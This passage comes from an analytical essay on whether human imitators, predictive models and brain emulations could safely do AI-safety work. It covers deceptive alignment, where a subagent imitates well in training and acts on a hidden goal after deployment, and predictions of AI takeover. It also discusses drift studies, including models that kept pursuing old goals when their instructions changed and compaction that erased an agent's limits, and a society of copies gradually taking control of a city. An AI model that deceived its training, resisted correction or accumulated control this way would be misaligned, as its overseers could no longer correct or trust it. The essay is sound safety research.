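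This argument is persuasive for a program that makes isolated predictions, but Cohen's copies would send messages, receive replies and use those replies as input for their next action. The record would therefore contain repeated evidence that their outputs change the world. Cohen and Hutter can still say that anything after the current prediction is irrelevant to the subagent's goal. That is true if training scores each prediction separately. If training instead rewards a program for the outcome of a long series of actions, the later effects become relevant and the argument is much weaker.

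### The part that waits

The argument from deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and others first made in 2019 about AI in general, assumes a more cunning subagent. This subagent has a goal of its own and knows that training will change it if it imitates badly. To protect this goal, it imitates well throughout training, so its training record looks the same as an honest imitator's. It then acts on the goal once people deploy the system.

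Cohen and Hutter first question where the subagent would get these beliefs, because training shapes it only through its effect on the current prediction. It doesn't need to believe that its world continues after the next update to the network, or that a later version of the network would still be "it".

Their other objection is about how neural networks learn. A deceptive network must contain a part that works out what a person would do, and the subagent's only useful job during training is to approve that part's answer. A fixed "yes" would do that job equally well, so they argue that training should replace the subagent with one or put its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, to better use. Even if the two parts share parameters, the subagent's unused ability should decay, just as a network trained on audio will gradually get worse at it if it is then trained only on images.

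A small model of the subagent shows where this objection is weaker. Let h be the probability that the imitating part gives to the person's real action, and let g be the probability that the subagent approves it. The network's probability for the real action is g × h, and training reduces the error

−ln(g × h) = −ln g − ln h

If the subagent turns an internal signal z into g by the usual S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), training pushes z upwards with a force of 1 − g. At g = 0.99 the force is 0.01, and at g = 0.999999 it is a millionth. So the more fully the subagent cooperates, the less this part of the error changes it. A subagent that always approves during training also scores exactly as well as a fixed "yes", so the error alone doesn't favour either.

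Something else has to remove it, such as competition for parameters or a built-in preference for simple networks. Cohen and Hutter rely on both. Both effects are real, but nobody knows how strong they would be in a very large network with capacity to spare. Cohen and Hutter say their argument is not conclusive and that they trust it less than arguments that don't depend on the network's design.

It is easier to get an existing language model to solve a problem by having it imitate a person solving it than by making the solution useful for predicting someone. This is weak evidence that today's models plan because people plan, and don't imitate people as a means to some other end. Some researchers expect this to reverse as models grow, because a full description of a brain is very long, and an inner reasoner that knew about evolution and culture could infer much of it more easily than a simple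 learner could memorise it.

### Simulating researchers and predicting them

An imitator with no hidden goals can still give dangerous answers if its operators ask it about the future. John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, found that people who propose having simulated researchers work out how to make AI safe can mean two quite different plans. One would run copies of the researchers for a long time in a stable environment that suits their work. The other would ask a language model to predict what the researchers will write, for example with the prompt "a johnswentworth post from the year 2050".

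The prediction has to allow for everything that could happen before 2050. If the model predicts that an AI will have taken over by then, its most accurate answer is whatever that AI would publish under Wentworth's name. That text might persuade readers to help bring about the takeover, even though the model made no mistake and has no bad intentions.

A weaker model would avoid this danger, but only by repeating what Wentworth has already written, which is not useful. The operators need a model capable enough to predict new human ideas but not capable enough to predict the AI's ideas. Nobody knows how wide that range of capability is, or whether it exists. Wentworth suggested asking for work from the near future first and reading it carefully before going further.

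Operators might try to fix this by telling the model that the future is safe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is difficult. Operators can use a prompt to tell the model what somebody observed, but they can't use it to guarantee that what was observed is true. If a camera watches a diamond in a vault, they can ask what happens after the camera shows the diamond still there, but not what happens after the diamond really is still there, because a thief could have put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, a headline from 2050 announcing that AI is under control could come from a safe world or from one where an AI runs the newspapers.

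Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless considered careful prompting of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from them. They thought it would be easier to give a model the sole goal of predicting accurately than to give it almost any other goal. Their plan also requires the model to be "myopic", meaning it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never shapes one to make a later one easier. The rebuttal about attention depends on the same condition.

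### Five bits and twenty bits

Wentworth measures the difficulty in bits. If the model gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of avoiding an AI takeover, the operators need five bits of optimization pressure. The model's odds in favour of a takeover are 31 to 1. A reassuring headline that is twice as likely in a safe world as in one an AI has taken over is worth one bit, and reduces the odds to 15.5 to 1. Five such headlines, each providing independent evidence, would make the odds about even.

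If the chance of avoiding a takeover is one in a million, the operators need 20 bits, and the worlds without a takeover are mostly very strange. In some, for instance, an asteroid may have hit the Earth, which prevents a takeover but also ends the research. Asking for a future without a takeover would then be far too vague, so the operators would have to describe the world they wanted in detail, perhaps by directly changing the model's internal picture of the world. Researchers had done this for simple facts, but Wentworth doubted that their methods could handle anything so complicated. The conclusion was that imitating people can provide only a limited number of bits, so it helps most when humanity is already close to safety.

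One commenter objected that an improbable world isn't always hard to predict. A particular sequence of rain and sun over 30 days might have a probability of one in a billion, or 30 bits, and still be ordinary weather. Operators could specify weather that affected turnout in certain districts and so elected politicians who favoured strict rules on AI. The commenter admitted that the model might then decide an AI was controlling the weather. The commenter seems right to measure the danger by how the extra details compare with an AI explanation, which the number of bits alone can't show.

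Another commenter proposed that the model predict one day of the researcher's work, then restart the same day with a researcher who remembers none of the previous days but can read the notes from all of them. The model could simulate a thousand days of research this way without predicting a distant future, and the operators could sometimes check it against the living researcher. The method resembles Ought's relay and has the same burden of reading notes, but here the same person writes and reads them.

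The commenter said that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the model assigns a 10% chance to a takeover this year, the chance on any one day is about 0.03%. But if it simulates the day anew each time, the chance that at least one of a thousand simulated days includes a takeover is about 24%, and one such day could corrupt the notes for all the later ones. The commenter proposed giving the model enough information about the present to be confident that no takeover was under way.

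### What tests of imitation have found

All these arguments concern imitators much better than any that exist. The broadest test of today's models comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who combined 20 collections of human answers to questions about moral dilemmas, risky choices, opinions and personality. A model had to predict what share of a group would choose each option. Its score was

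100 × (1 − distance from the true shares / distance of an even split from the true shares)

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a prediction of an even split scores 0. If 70% of people say yes, a model that predicts 58% scores 40, because its prediction is 8 of the 20 percentage points from an even split to the truth. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below 0. Giving models more time to reason made little difference, perhaps because people often answer such questions without much reasoning.

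Models did best on stated opinions and worse on choices. On questions about conspiracy beliefs and willingness to manipulate others, even the best models often did worse than predicting an even split of answers. These errors matter because anyone deciding whether to trust a copy with power would especially want to know how selfish or manipulative the original might become, and a model that makes everyone look nicer than they are would hide that.

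Newer models predict whole populations much better, at least on surveys. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 misplaced about 6% of answers on opinion surveys and about 3% on a set of new questions. Cohen's plan requires predicting individuals, which is harder. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives updated results for the 1,052 Americans whom the Stanford team interviewed, and its latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

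| How the study predicted a person's survey answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers as well | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

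The 72.8% is 92% of people's own consistency, up from the 85% the team first reported. But always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on that scale without any knowledge of the individual. The interview and survey answers close about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency.

The interview and survey answers didn't help with the five economic games, in which participants could win real money by cooperating with or exploiting each other. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 without them, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks. The simulated players also behaved more like money-maximisers than the real ones did. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the Stanford results the strongest evidence available on copying particular people, but adds that they cover only recorded answers. Nobody asked the participants' friends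 to talk to the copies, or followed the copies over time.

Everyday behaviour is harder still to predict. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) tested models on three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Given a user's history, models had to predict what the user would watch, like, buy or say to customer service. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55, against 56.11 for people who studied the same records. The simulated users were too active, too polite and too similar to one another. Differences between real users were more than three times as large as the variation in a single user's behaviour from one occasion to the next. Among simulated users, they were only slightly larger.

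A low average error can hide this sameness. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models kept their average error low by describing a typical person, whoever they were supposed to imitate. Training a model specifically to imitate helps with style. A small model in *MIMESIS* (2026) matched real chatbot users on 94.0% of checks on features such as tone, technical skill and pace, compared with 80.6% for the much more capable Claude Opus 5. As Yudkowsky's calculator would suggest, greater ability doesn't guarantee better imitation. But a model could match a person's tone perfectly and still make very different decisions.

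### Why rewards pull a model away from people

Once a language model has learned to predict text, companies train it further to follow instructions and give good answers, often by reinforcement learning. This can make it imitate people less accurately. If 60% of people would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no, a faithful imitator answers yes 60% of the time. If it earns a point whenever it agrees with a randomly chosen person, it earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average, but it could earn 0.6 by always answering yes. The reward therefore favours always giving the majority's answer over reproducing the group's mix of answers.

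Hu and colleagues found this pattern when they compared 13 models before and after instruction training. The training raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, because the models became better at following the task. The benefit shrank steadily as human opinion became more divided, and on the most divided questions the training lowered scores. The researchers trace the difference to two ways of using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training to predict text penalises a model for leaving out anything people say, while reinforcement learning rewards it for concentrating on the best answers, even if it drops the rest.

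The answers that reinforcement learning drops may include those of the one person in a hundred who would refuse an order or report a crime. Reinforcement learning also brings back the X-and-only-X problem, because it selects whatever scores well. In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano described the risk that training that rewards X can produce an agent that wants Y and whose actions serve both. A developer who starts with a faithful imitator and uses rewards to make it more productive loses some of the reason to trust it, and nobody can yet measure how much.

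### Partial brains

Brain emulation is much further away, though it might avoid these difficulties because it copies the mechanism that produces a person's behaviour. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls a human emulation within our lifetime a "monumental task", with only a few hundred researchers working on it. One researcher told the McGovern Institute at MIT that scientists don't agree on how good an emulation would have to be. Another researcher there considers a small worm the most promising place to start.

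*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful. It argues that trying to build one is dangerous anyway, because researchers will first learn to copy parts of the brain, such as the cortex's learning rules, and AI companies could use those parts to build something powerful that isn't human. On this account, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem makes the world less safe, and only the last few per cent bring the benefit.

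Missing data make this worse. Researchers will probably never record every cell in a living human brain, so they may use machine learning to fill the gaps, training the model until it works. Finding some mechanism that works is easier than finding the one people have. The essay describes a hypothetical near-emulation that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, long enough to pass a short test of fidelity, and then slowly becomes something else as its artificial learning rules take effect.

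Some readers disputed how much AI companies would gain. One argued that neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of studies of the cortex, so a complete wiring map would add little that AI developers could use. In this reader's view, the map could reveal much more about the older parts of the brain that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion, which someone trying to build a kind AI would need to understand. Another reader pointed out that AI companies are making rapid progress without help from brain research. The essay's defender replied that an emulation could rescue humanity only if it had some ability that AI still lacked, and that the project would have put that ability into a computer before it had emulated a complete person.

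That reply is strong against hopes of overtaking AI with emulations, but weaker against a project that only maps connections and never tries to run a mind. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions the benefit of even successful emulation, because emulations would probably be uncompetitive with purpose-built AI. It argues that they would be valuable mostly in one narrow case, where a worldwide ban on advanced AI gives the technology time to mature.

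## What long subjective time does to a human-like mind

Even a perfect emulation would match its original only at the moment it started, because it would then learn, remember and change as people do. At s = 100, a copy of a 40-year-old would pass the age of the oldest person on record, 122, in about ten months, and would live through a thousand subjective years in ten real ones.

Developers can check whether a copy gives good tax advice by asking the original person the same questions, but they can't check what the original would believe after a thousand years, because no human has lived that long. There may not even be one right answer about what the original would believe, because people's beliefs depend on what happens to them.

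### A million copies of Joe

In an online discussion of imitation, a critic asked the proposer of an elaborate safety plan why a much simpler one wouldn't work. If researchers could find a learning program that matched an adult called Joe, they could run a million copies at 100 times his speed to work on the dangers of AI. The proposer replied that it might be hard to imitate a person faithfully for a thousand years, and that it was unclear what would count as a correct imitation. The proposer added that running many copies for shorter times would still be powerful, but probably much less capable than kinds of AI that are easier to build.

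The two disagreed about whether an imitator could capture the way Joe learns. The critic gave the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. The critic was sure that an imitator could not study a full record of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster (a rating of about 2500) and then reach 3500, far above any human, just by extending the pattern. The critic thought an imitator of a person would likewise capture how people work things out over seconds, but not over months. The proposer saw no obstacle in principle, given better algorithms and as much practice as AlphaZero had.

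If the critic is right, developers would have to add some other way of learning, and the copy's later views would come partly from that method, not only from Joe. As an example, the critic imagined a Pac-Man program that first learns from players who are kind to the ghosts, then trains for a high score and soon stops being kind.

Even a small fault in how a copy learns could matter over a long enough time. Let x be how far some trait, such as honesty, has moved from where it started. Each subjective year adds a random step of about one unit and a steady push b, while a share k of the distance gets corrected:

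x(next year) = (1 − k) × x(this year) + b + random step

If nothing pushes or corrects the trait, random steps will typically leave it about 32 units from its starting point after a thousand years (√1,000). A steady push of a tenth of a unit a year, which a one-year comparison with the original would probably miss, adds another 100 units. But if something corrects a tenth of the trait's distance from its starting point every year, the random steps leave it only about 2.3 units away, and the push adds one more. In ordinary life, family, friends and the law do some of this correcting, but a society of copies would have to provide its own.

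### A goal defined by what someone would conclude

Some proposals rely on very long reflection instead of trying to avoid it. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, worked out a precise version of an idea that Bostrom had named. In indirect normativity, nobody writes down what an AI should value. The designers describe a process that would work it out, and the AI's goal is whatever that process would produce. The forum thread *formalizing value extrapolation* discusses the construction, which goes roughly as follows:

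1. The designers record data about one person's brain. They define H as the mathematical model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data.
2. They define T, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time. T needs only a mathematical description, so nobody has to build it.
3. H uses T for as long as H likes. H might first create a pleasant place to work, then add colleagues by copying itself, emulating other people or simulating whole worlds like Earth.
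4. The process eventually outputs a single number, U, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

The people inside the process can use the number to guide the AI because they may simulate it and watch what it does. For example, they could give a high number only if the AI replaced itself with a better kind of agent.

The AI only has to reason about the likely result of this process, without running it, much as a builder can guess that a client would object to a house without doors. If people can tell that H would condemn torture, an AI that reasons as well as they do should also be able to tell, and so avoid torture.

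Christiano presented this as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control AI.

He hoped that reflection would converge, meaning that after enough thought, more thought would change little. The designers would then only need to predict how people reflect, without a theory of human values. In the equation above, this amounts to hoping that k is above zero and that the trait moves towards something worth wanting. But two copies of H could settle on different views if one read a persuasive book in its first year and the other in its five-hundredth. Christiano has said that people have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and that these develop differently depending on the order of events.

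### What could go wrong inside the process

One participant in the thread asked readers to imagine being locked in a box for life to decide whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. After ten years they might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H would have unlimited computing power, so it could make its surroundings extremely pleasant and would not have to work alone.

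Other participants thought this freedom was a danger. Someone who controls everything around them might start with an attractive companion, drift into permanent pleasure and never return to the question. Early choices about the environment could shape all the later ones. Designing one's own world might also change a person's character, as an untested psychedelic drug might. H would also have to create a whole productive society while keeping its own values steady, which one participant considered far too hard for one person.

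Christiano also pointed out that H would soon notice that no real computer has unlimited power and conclude that it was living in a hypothetical situation. Christiano expected that this discovery would change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter. A related objection was that H's values might be largely selfish, in which case the simulated people could direct the AI to serve them instead of the living.

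An AI may also be unable to work out what U favours. Suppose the designers replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but that nobody can practically reverse. The definition would be just as precise, and people would still know that U disfavours torture, but an AI couldn't learn that from the definition alone. One reply was that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or ask people directly. The objector doubted that anyone could answer such questions without a formal definition of "torture". Until the AI understood its goal, it might also seize resources to help work the goal out, without knowing which kinds of harm to avoid.

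### Whether the outer AI could influence the answer

The AI wants U to be high, and the people who determine U may simulate the AI before they decide, so its choices can affect what they see. A participant worried that the AI might behave in whatever way led them to an answer that was easy to satisfy.

The suggested defence was for the people inside to take no input from the AI and to treat a simulation of it like any other dangerous program. This protects their deliberation, but Christiano wanted them to be able to watch the AI's reasoning when they decided how to reward it. Another participant thought they might drop the barrier once they understood enough theory to do so safely. Getting that decision right would depend on their judgment after a very long time in strange conditions.

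A later thread, *an argument against indirect normativity*, reports another objection that Christiano agreed was serious. The poster withheld the details, but the replies mostly discussed blackmail, in which one agent gains control of another through credible threats. One participant answered that human researchers inside the process could refuse to bargain until they knew how to do it well. That seems right for a careful person at the start, but over a long deliberation the researchers would have many chances to feel ready before they were.

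Christiano later worked on a different formulation, partly because hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions. In this version, the AI predicts what people living in a possible future would say they want next. Ideally, those people should be indistinguishable from the ones who will really exist.

### Human safety problems

Learned programs often fail when their inputs differ from their training data, or when someone designs an input to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. Dai called these "human safety problems" and argued in 2018 that researchers should not start by assuming that people are safe.

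In one of Dai's examples, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has evolved creatures that seem conscious. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if an identical game is running elsewhere? Human instincts developed without such cases. Leaving the game on isn't necessarily safe either, since it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Fast copies would face these questions about themselves whenever their operators paused, saved or duplicated them.

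A person who gained great power, or could suddenly think much faster, might also become corrupt, or become so excited about the technologies they could develop that they gave too little thought to the consequences.

Arguments can mislead people as well. One reader of Dai's post trusted instinct more than reflection, because a grand theory might justify killing a whole class of people even though the killing feels wrong. Dai replied that instincts come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted far outside it. But he agreed that reflection often goes wrong, and came to see each as a check on the other. A thousand years of thought would produce many theories, and it is unclear whether people would still instinctively reject the bad ones, since people get used to ideas that once felt wrong.

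Dai suggested relying on people in better conditions than real life provides, such as emulations in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, with company and no powerful manipulators. A critic would often trust people actually in a situation over idealised people judging it from far away. Christiano answered that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgment. But each such experience also takes them further from the familiar conditions meant to keep them safe.

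### Drift and learning

A mind can change over a long time without anything going wrong. Most adults hold views that would have surprised them at fifteen, and are glad they changed. We can distinguish learning, which the person would endorse if they saw clearly how it happened, from drift, which they would regret.

Suppose two copies of a judge decide, after fifty subjective years, that courts should abolish prison sentences. One has studied reoffending in a hundred countries, while the other has spent the time with colleagues who agreed with everything it said. Each can give a long and sincere argument, and each believes the original judge would agree if she knew more.

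The original judge may reject both copies' views because she hasn't done the fifty years of study. Each copy will approve of its own views, since it evaluates them by the values it now has. Even a copy that notices a mistake may not report it. In his later formulation, Christiano noted that people who came to regret an early decision might keep quiet because undoing it would mean that their own world never existed.

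Operators could start ten copies from the same point and give them different books and colleagues. If the copies reached very different conclusions, chance differences in their experiences had probably shaped those conclusions, which would be a useful warning. If they agreed, the shared conclusion might be correct, or it might reflect a bias that all ten had from the start.

Tests of AI have the same difficulty. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to manage the queue in a simulated emergency room by putting insured patients first. Deaths in the queue and messages from the administration put pressure on the models to treat the sickest first. The paper measured drift as the share of all possible pairs of patients that were in the wrong order according to the instructions. A model that switched to treating the sickest first would score as drifting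 whenever it put an uninsured patient ahead of an insured one, although many people would call the change an improvement.

### Copies that grow old and copies that start again

Developers could avoid much of this by running each copy for only a short subjective time. In an HCH tree, each person stops after answering one question. With the daily restart, which was proposed as a guard against predicting a future AI's writing, a fresh copy starts each morning with the notes from all earlier days.

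Restarting has a large advantage for safety because developers can compare the copy with the living person. If the copy does something odd on its thousandth day, they can give the living person the same notes and see what that person does. They cannot do this with a copy that has been thinking continuously for a century.

The restarted copy loses whatever it can't write down. A violinist could not pass on a year of practice in a notebook, and a researcher's sense of which ideas are promising may be just as hard to record. Notes also take time to read. If each day adds one page and a page takes two minutes to read, then after 240 days reading the notes takes a full eight-hour day. From then on, each copy must rely on summaries and on earlier copies' decisions about what to leave out. The copy's circumstances are also not quite normal, because it may know that it will end that evening. A participant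 in the 2012 thread feared that a simulated person in this position would think about death instead of the problem.

A long-lived copy keeps its skills and its feel for the work, but it becomes steadily less like the person the developers decided to trust. Its experience also makes it harder to replace, so operators will have a reason to keep it running even after they begin to doubt it.

Restarting doesn't remove drift if the notes passed to each new copy can drift. A thousand years of daily restarts would produce 365,000 days of notes, and a copy with one day to read them would have to trust most of their conclusions. Menon and colleagues tested something close to this. Language models managed a fictional hedge fund and had to maximise profit, while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps. The researchers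 then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Several continued to stray from the goal, and only two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, consistently returned to it.

In a variant where the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but they often failed to sell the shares their predecessor had bought. A restarted human copy might similarly hold on to a predecessor's promises and half-finished projects, even if it would never have made or started them itself.

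A model's own past can have a similar effect. When Menon and colleagues changed the instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A copy that never drifts may therefore also be hard to correct.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes two failures in language models, each of which fits one of the two designs. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts (the text a model has in front of it), so errors build up even if each context is short. Copies that restart face this danger. In binding drift, a long context still contains both the goal and the thing it concerns, but the model loses the connection between them. A long-lived copy might similarly remember that it had promised to protect something but forget what it had promised to protect.

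An intermediate design could let each copy run for a subjective year before restarting. A year is long enough to learn a good deal, and developers could still compare the copy with a person who had spent a real year on the same work. They can't do this for a copy that has run for a subjective century, so a natural limit on how long each copy runs is the length of the longest test they are willing to run with real people.

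### How language models change over long runs

Researchers have measured drift in language models, but nobody can measure it in a human emulation yet. The models in these tests change mostly because text accumulates in their context, not because they learn as a brain does. The results therefore apply most directly to copies made by prompting a model to play a person.

Such copies can drift out of character quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which copies of the model LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other and drifted significantly from their assigned personalities within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews possible causes. The original instruction may lose influence as it becomes a smaller part of a growing conversation, and training that rewards agreeable answers may make the drift worse.

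In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models playing characters became less like those characters as conversations went on, and more like the same models with no character assigned. This happened well before the conversations reached the models' length limits. A prompted copy of Joe would therefore gradually turn back into the company's assistant rather than become an older Joe, though it might still answer to his name.

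According to research discussed in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, when models talk without a human partner, their character may settle into whatever mode their training reinforced most. The paper also reports an earlier finding that encouraging models to debate made their personas less stable. Both findings count against using debate to keep a society of prompted copies faithful.

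The subject of a conversation also affects how far a model moves from its usual assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several areas, in which the models' internal activity was measured along a direction associated with that persona. Three models stayed close to the persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in conversations about emotional problems or about AI and self-awareness. Deliberators in Christiano's process would spend much of their time on the kinds of questions that moved the models away, so a model's steadiness while programming might be a poor guide to how it would behave there.

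The largest set of real working sessions comes from Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, who collected 57, mostly of people programming with AI agents. The longest part of their study followed one session of 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points, they copied the state of the conversation, asked the copy an unrelated question such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded it. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the model's normal assistant persona. The drift score was

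average score after meaningless filler text − average score after the real session

with the filler matched for length. Of 23 models, 17 had drifted by at least 0.3 points. In a fresh chat, for example, a model might deny having preferences, but after hours of work it would name Python and explain why.

The drift had often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Compaction, which replaces old parts of a conversation with a summary, did not reliably remove it, but one short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly every model tested. Text from unrelated sessions caused similar drift, so the models seem to have been adapting to the style of work rather than building up a personal history. Ding and colleagues measured how the models talked and make no claim about lasting identity, and a model that says it likes Python hasn't necessarily changed its goals.

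More seriously, compaction can erase limits on what an agent may do, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work for long periods. The agent then continues without those limits, and nothing in the summary shows that they existed.

The survey also describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The collapses showed no clear connection with how full the model's context was, so a larger memory might not prevent them. A developer who saw only the average result or a few successful runs could easily conclude that the agent was stable. Reading 20 million tokens at 250 words a minute would take a person about a thousand hours, or half a working year. Some proposals would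 give a copy a millennium, which is two thousand times as long.

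## Whether human likeness still limits what the whole system does

Even if developers prevented drift, so that every copy kept doing what its original would have done, they would still have built a society of a million fast minds that can all work towards one aim. No person has ever belonged to such a society. Human likeness might limit what each copy does without limiting what the society does. Before the six rebuttals, Cohen and Hutter open their defence of imitation with an argument that seems to cover both the copies and the society.

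### What no human has ever done

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a person on both counts, whereas training pushes imitators towards being indistinguishable from people. Cohen and Hutter therefore think that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must justify every step very carefully.

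This argument is convincing for one imitator doing one person's work. It is weaker for a million copies, because people may have failed to take over the world for lack of ability as well as lack of desire, and the copies would inherit the lack of desire but perhaps not the lack of ability. Many rulers have conquered as much as they could, so lack of ability must explain a good part of why nobody has taken over the world.

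A group of copies could take over even if each copy were a good imitation. Suppose a city lets copies of one conscientious administrator run its accounts, then its water supply, then its police rosters. Each copy does the job as she would, including asking for extra access when the job needs it. After some years, nobody outside the group knows how to run the city, so nobody can overrule the group. A developer who compared any one copy with the administrator would still find nothing wrong.

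Groups of people already do things that no member could do alone. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports preliminary evidence that groups often beat individuals of similar average intelligence at mental tasks. Hubinger and colleagues, however, say that simulating many slightly superhuman minds for long subjective periods doesn't take a system beyond slightly superhuman intelligence, which they define by what the system can do on individual tasks. They may be right, but people can already do most of the tasks involved in running a country, and a limit on how hard a task the copies can do doesn't limit how many of those tasks they control.

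The argument from human likeness is stronger against extinction than against the copies, or the people who own them, taking control. A faithful copy of a decent person wouldn't want everyone to die, and having a million colleagues gives it no obvious reason to start wanting that.

### Ten rare acts a year

A million copies at s = 100 live 100 million subjective years in each calendar year. If a person would commit some drastic act once in ten million years of life, the copies should commit it

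1,000,000 × 100 / 10,000,000 = 10

times a year, or about once every five weeks.

But eight billion people live eight billion person-years every year. At the same rate, they would commit the act 800 times a year, so the copies would add only 1.25% to the total. Societies already live with rare poisoners and saboteurs. If the copies bring a new danger, it must come from how they differ from eight billion strangers, which is that they share motives, can coordinate easily, and are faster than everyone else.

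Shared motives change how the acts are distributed. If the copies choose independently, about ten of them act alone each year, and 999,999 others can help to stop each one. If they always choose alike, the chance that the act happens in a given calendar year is only one in 100,000, even though each copy lives 100 subjective years in that time, but a million copies then do it together. The expected number of acts is ten a year in both cases. A society could probably survive ten lone saboteurs a year, but might not survive a million at once. The million might also act sooner than the expected 100,000 years, because an order or a persuasive message that every copy receives on the same day could trigger them.

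Shared motives also make it easier to find accomplices. A human saboteur who needs a hundred helpers has to approach people who may refuse or call the police, whereas a copy that has found a reason to act can expect the same reason to persuade the other copies.

Speed then leaves everyone else less time to respond. If the authorities take a day to notice a problem and act, each copy has had 100 subjective days, and the whole group about 270,000 subjective years. If the copies work without rest, they do as much in a year as 440 million full-time employees. The rest of humanity does more work, but for millions of employers with different aims.

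### Keeping the best of many human answers

Operators can also use many copies to choose between possible answers. Suppose a charity has 1,000 copies of its fundraiser each draft a letter, and sends the one that scores best with simulated donors. The fundraiser could have written any of these letters herself. But if the charity sends 250 letters a year this way, nearly all of them will be as good as her best few in a thousand, and no human fundraiser writes that well so consistently.

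Researchers call this method best-of-n. Rank everything the person might write from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best, and let u be a letter's rank. For an ordinary letter, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of n letters, a value near u is n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected letters:

KL(selected ‖ person) = log n − (n − 1)/n

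*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as an upper limit and gives the formula n − 1 − log n for the divergence in the opposite direction. With natural logarithms, the results are in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

| Letters compared (n) | KL(selected ‖ person) | KL(person ‖ selected) | Largest increase in any letter's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
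| 10 | 1.4 nats | 6.7 nats | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 992 nats | 1,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | about a million nats | a million times |

The true divergence can be much smaller than the formula's value when the person has few options. If the fundraiser wrote only two different letters, equally often, the divergence could never exceed log 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many drafts the charity compared. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows true divergences levelling off below the formula's value in this way.

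Choosing the best of a thousand drafts produces a divergence of less than six nats when measured from the selected letters, but almost a thousand when measured from the person's ordinary letters, because the selection nearly eliminates most of what she would write. Cohen's guarantee for a copy that defers to living people limits the divergence in this second direction. If operators start with such a copy and keep only its best work, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the copy itself hasn't changed.

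Like any large search, selecting the best of many outputs also picks out rare harmful ones that score well. Suppose that once in 50,000 drafts the fundraiser carelessly writes a letter that frightens lonely pensioners into giving, and that it raises more money than any other draft. If she writes 250 letters with one draft each, the chance that she sends at least one like this is about 0.5%, but it rises to over 99% if the charity sends the best of a thousand drafts each time.

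### A limit on selection, and how it weakens

A quantilizer selects more cautiously by ranking the actions a person might take and picking at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each. The safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the idea. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives its main guarantee, that the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from relying on the person. That limit is ten times for the top 10% of actions and a hundred times for the top 1%.

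The proof is short. Choosing from the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely, because it squeezes the whole probability into a tenth of the options. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, then

Σ c(a) × P(quantilizer picks a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ c(a) × P(person picks a)

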